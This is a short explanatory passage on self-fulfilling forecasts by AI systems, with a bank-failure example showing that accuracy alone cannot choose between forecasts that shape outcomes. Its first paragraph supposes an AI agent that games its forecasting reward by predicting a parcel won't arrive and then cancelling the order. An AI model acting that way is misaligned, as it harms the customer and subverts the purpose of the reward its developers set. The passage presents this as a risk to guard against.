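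This has little effect on ordinary pretraining, because the text a model learns to predict already exists. Training on past events is also safe, because their outcomes are fixed. The incentive appears when developers reward a system for live forecasts that people act on, and it grows if the system can also act on its own. For example, an AI agent rewarded for predicting whether a parcel will arrive on Friday could improve its record by predicting that it won't and then cancelling the order.

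When a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, honesty doesn't always settle which forecast to publish. Suppose publishing a 10% forecast that a bank will fail would lead to a 10% chance of failure, and publishing a 90% forecast would lead to a 90% chance. Either forecast would be honest, and both have an expected Brier penalty of 0.09, so accuracy gives no reason to choose between them. But depositors would be much better off with the 10% forecast. Because the forecast partly determines what happens, the system's developers need to judge it as they would any other action that affects people.
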